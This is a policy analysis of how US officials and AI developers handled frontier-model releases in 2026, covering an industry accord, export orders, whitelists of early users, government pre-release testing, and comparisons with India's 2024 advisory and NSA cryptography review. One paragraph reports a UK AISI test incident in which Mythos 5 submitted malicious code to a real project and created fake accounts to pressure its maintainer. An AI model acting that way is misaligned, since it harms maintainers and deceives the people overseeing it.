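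Under the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, auditors assess whether controls "are operating as intended". A company could pass with controls that work as designed but allow more risk than the public would accept. None of the four layers gives an auditor or an official the power to block a release. A board committee could use its ordinary authority to require the company to fix a fault before launch, but the signatories did not promise to wait. If an auditor reported that a company's monitoring had failed, the company could release its next model the same day and arguably still comply with the accord, as long as it was repairing the fault.

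## What each case established for the next

The accord leaves release decisions to the companies, so earlier cases are a better guide than its text to what will happen when the next powerful model is ready. None of the 2026 restrictions set a legal precedent, because Commerce withdrew the Fable 5 order before any judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

A case can still set a precedent in a looser sense. People may repeat what they did before. Officials may use a legal power and find that it works because the company obeys. Companies may start planning for the same thing to happen again, even if it never does.

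| Case | Repeated by 4 December? | Legal power shown to be usable? | What companies can now expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Yes; OpenAI and Google also gave selected organisations their strongest cyber tools first | None involved | A restricted first stage for models with strong cyber skills |
| Fable 5 order | No | Yes in practice, though no court has upheld it | A recall with almost no notice |
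| GPT-5.6 request | In part; officials reportedly cleared later lists of early users | None involved | Officials who want to see the list |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not by another company | None involved | Little, since OpenAI published no standard for others to follow |
| Anthropic's November release pause | Too recent to judge | None involved | Little, since it has no end date |

The order on Fable 5 changed expectations the most, although Commerce has used this power only once. The Atlantic Council concluded that officials can suspend a developer's main product under criteria the public has never seen. Anthropic later warned its investors about similar action.

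Export-control decisions mostly escape judicial review, and a company that agrees to a government request has nothing to challenge in court. Developers therefore have less protection than Just Security suggested when it predicted that courts would quickly stop officials from running a permit system without a statute behind it. That prediction may still be right about a formal permit system.

### Who approves the early users

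In July, CNBC reported that the White House was choosing early users for Anthropic and OpenAI, the first sign that officials had repeated what they did with GPT-5.6. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reproduces the report. Some reports connected the selection of users to a programme called Gold Eagle. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, citing Bloomberg, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross announced on 14 July that the programme had begun earlier that month. The Treasury and the departments of Homeland Security and Defense had designed it with AI companies to exchange information about software flaws, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute was helping to build the platform. Developers could also voluntarily submit models for assessment. The programme closely resembles the clearinghouse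 that Trump had ordered in June, and none of these functions involves choosing a developer's customers.

Quartz (2026) reports a different description from one of CNBC's sources, who said Gold Eagle would create a central body with authority to decide which partners received new models. Only that source supports the claim about Gold Eagle. The broader claim that officials clear early users has better support in the withheld messages about cleared partners, which run to 17 September, but officials may have been doing this through another office.

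By September, companies wanted to be on the list but did not understand it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as one of the most sought-after in corporate America. In June, Representative Lori Trahan had complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law or process, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

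Google's programme for Gemini 4 Argon may be an exception. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* tells organisations to apply through their Google Cloud account team and says that Google itself checks their security history and ethical record. Google may also have shown officials its list, but the public evidence suggests that it chose its partners much as Anthropic had in April.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

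Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to American organisations only. It had been expanding Project Glasswing abroad before the export order, but the list Lutnick approved on 26 June was also entirely American. Lutnick had since lifted the controls, and no known order required the new limit. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to bring in more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The company and the government therefore seem to have agreed to bring back a restriction that began under an order.

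The limit also kept the model from UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times story that ITPro cites.

Three weeks later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said that the administration wanted to secure US systems first, that the developers were American companies, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier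 model".

The security argument makes some sense. If a new model can find flaws in American government software, officials would like to fix them before more people can use the model. UK AISI had also had an accident during one of its tests in July. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed, and no report suggests that the American request was a response to this incident.

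But a British delay also has a downside for Americans. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If the better-funded tester has to wait, developers may learn about some faults later, perhaps after the first customers have the model.

UK AISI kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked Mythos 5.1, but the Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The British testers therefore had time to report problems with at least one of the autumn's strongest models before it came out. OpenAI may have shared Astra before it received the request, or after American agencies had finished. The institute's October investigation of Mythos 5 suggests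 that it could still use that older model too.

It is unclear whether officials want the British to wait a few days or indefinitely. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the review framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The reviews since August

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting on 4 August accepted the review framework. If the framework worked as Trump's order described, several reviews should have taken place since then. Nobody has published a record of a particular model being reviewed, so the evidence has to come from release dates and statements by companies and officials.

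Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. To give officials the full 30 days before the first outside users got access, Anthropic would have had to hand over its models by 2 August, the day before the White House confirmed that the framework was finished, and OpenAI by 4 August, the day of the meeting. Both companies could have started early under their existing testing agreements with CAISI. If they did not, either officials had less than the maximum time or the companies did not use the new procedure for these models.

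When Google announced Argon on 30 September, it was still arranging access for the government, and it said general release would wait until US agencies and a small group of partners had finished testing, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*. Trump's order allows officials to test a model before such partners do, but they seem to have tested Argon at around the same time. Google released Argon to the public 13 days after the announcement, so officials had less than two weeks with it before then if they first received it at the announcement.

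No company is publicly known to have declined a review since August, and officials are not known to have refused a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. But a refusal under a voluntary system might never become public, because officials could ask for another month and the developer could announce the model a month later without mentioning the request.

Government testing around the time of release appears to have become normal for the largest developers, while long government delays have not. The senior official's remark about "every new frontier model" supports the first point, and the pace of releases between September and November supports the second. This evidence does not show whether the testing is thorough. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had recently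 asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Because the testing depends on such a small office, it could lapse if a few people leave.

### India's permission rule

A government can also announce control over releases and then drop it. In an advisory issued on 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users any AI model that was still under test or unreliable. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report within 15 days on what they had done to comply.

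The ministry had not explained how to apply for permission or how much testing a model needed. Almost any chatbot makes mistakes, so a company could hardly be sure its model was reliable enough to be exempt. Founders and investors objected within days. On 4 March the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and that start-ups did not need permission, although its text contained no such exemption.

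On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission. Platforms still had to label under-tested models.

The permission rule faded quickly because it affected a great many companies at once and gave them no procedure to follow. The ministry had no applications to process and no licensing staff whose jobs depended on the rule. The American requests of 2026 have lasted longer, partly because they involve only a few developers, who already had staff working with government testers. In June, OpenAI told customers that it wanted a more regular version, "a repeatable process for future model releases", as quoted in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026).

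### The NSA and cryptography papers

Cryptography is a closer comparison because it involved the NSA, a voluntary review and legal powers in the background. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish new methods of encryption, a subject the NSA had largely had to itself. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing such work could break export rules. The following year the government put a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after protests.

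The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, looked for an arrangement that both sides could accept. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group that included academics and the NSA's top lawyer. In its February 1981 report, the group recommended that authors send the agency their papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed, but authors could publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

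Some researchers did send in their papers, and the practice lasted through the decade. It was easy to accept because it delayed authors only a little and left them the final decision. In 1989, however, Xerox submitted a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer then passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

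The voluntary review never became a legal requirement, and it seems to have declined as cryptography grew into a large international field. By the mid-1990s the main dispute was over whether export rules could stop people from publishing encryption software.

Xerox was legally free to refuse, as OpenAI was in June, but both had other business with the government to consider. However, a cryptography paper needed only a clever author, and nobody could withdraw it once it was public. Only a handful of companies can build a frontier model, and they usually keep the weights private, so officials can watch them much more easily than they could watch cryptographers. Open-weight developers, many of them in China, are more like the cryptographers.

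The NSA's reported but unconfirmed request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause cryptography research would revive the old practice in a stronger form, because it would restrict the research as well as the finished paper. According to CNA, the White House said on 3 December that officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. That assessment makes an emergency pause harder to explain, though officials could still worry about what the companies might discover next.

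### Improvised exception or lasting habit

Officials may have been improvising in June 2026. Trump had signed his order only days earlier, and the framework did not exist yet. Gold reports that OpenAI accepted the limit on GPT-5.6 to get through a "strange moment" without federal rules, and quotes Brad Carson calling the Fable 5 episode "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's AI team, like its policy, as "taking shape on the fly". If officials were improvising, interventions like those in June should have become rarer once they had a settled procedure.

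The opposing reading is that the companies had made it easy for the government to ask for staged releases. Gold reports that OpenAI considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. Officials could therefore ask for a form of release that a rival had already used.

David Sacks blames Anthropic for the scrutiny. He said on a podcast, quoted by Gorge News Center, that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks conceded there was some truth in the warning. That concession weakens his complaint, because OpenAI was showing officials what GPT-5.6 could do, and they would probably have become worried even if Anthropic had said nothing.

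Some critics think the change goes well beyond an exception. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on 26 June that Trump's order had created a system of compulsory preapproval. After August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The view is therefore not confined to the president's opponents. But a licensing system normally refuses some applications, and neither a refusal nor a second order has come to light.

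The improvisation reading best fits the Fable 5 order, which responded to one reported fault and which Commerce has not repeated. The second reading better fits the lists of early users, since officials were still clearing names six weeks after finishing the framework, and Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to Americans when no order required it. Voluntary staging probably did not cause the government's interest, but it gave officials a method that companies found hard to reject because they had already called it responsible.

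This could discourage future warnings. A developer that saw what followed Anthropic's announcement in April might describe its model's dangers more quietly, or skip the limited preview so that officials have no list to ask about. So far the large developers have not done so. OpenAI rated Astra at its highest danger level in September, and Google limited Argon at the end of that month, although both companies knew what had happened in June.
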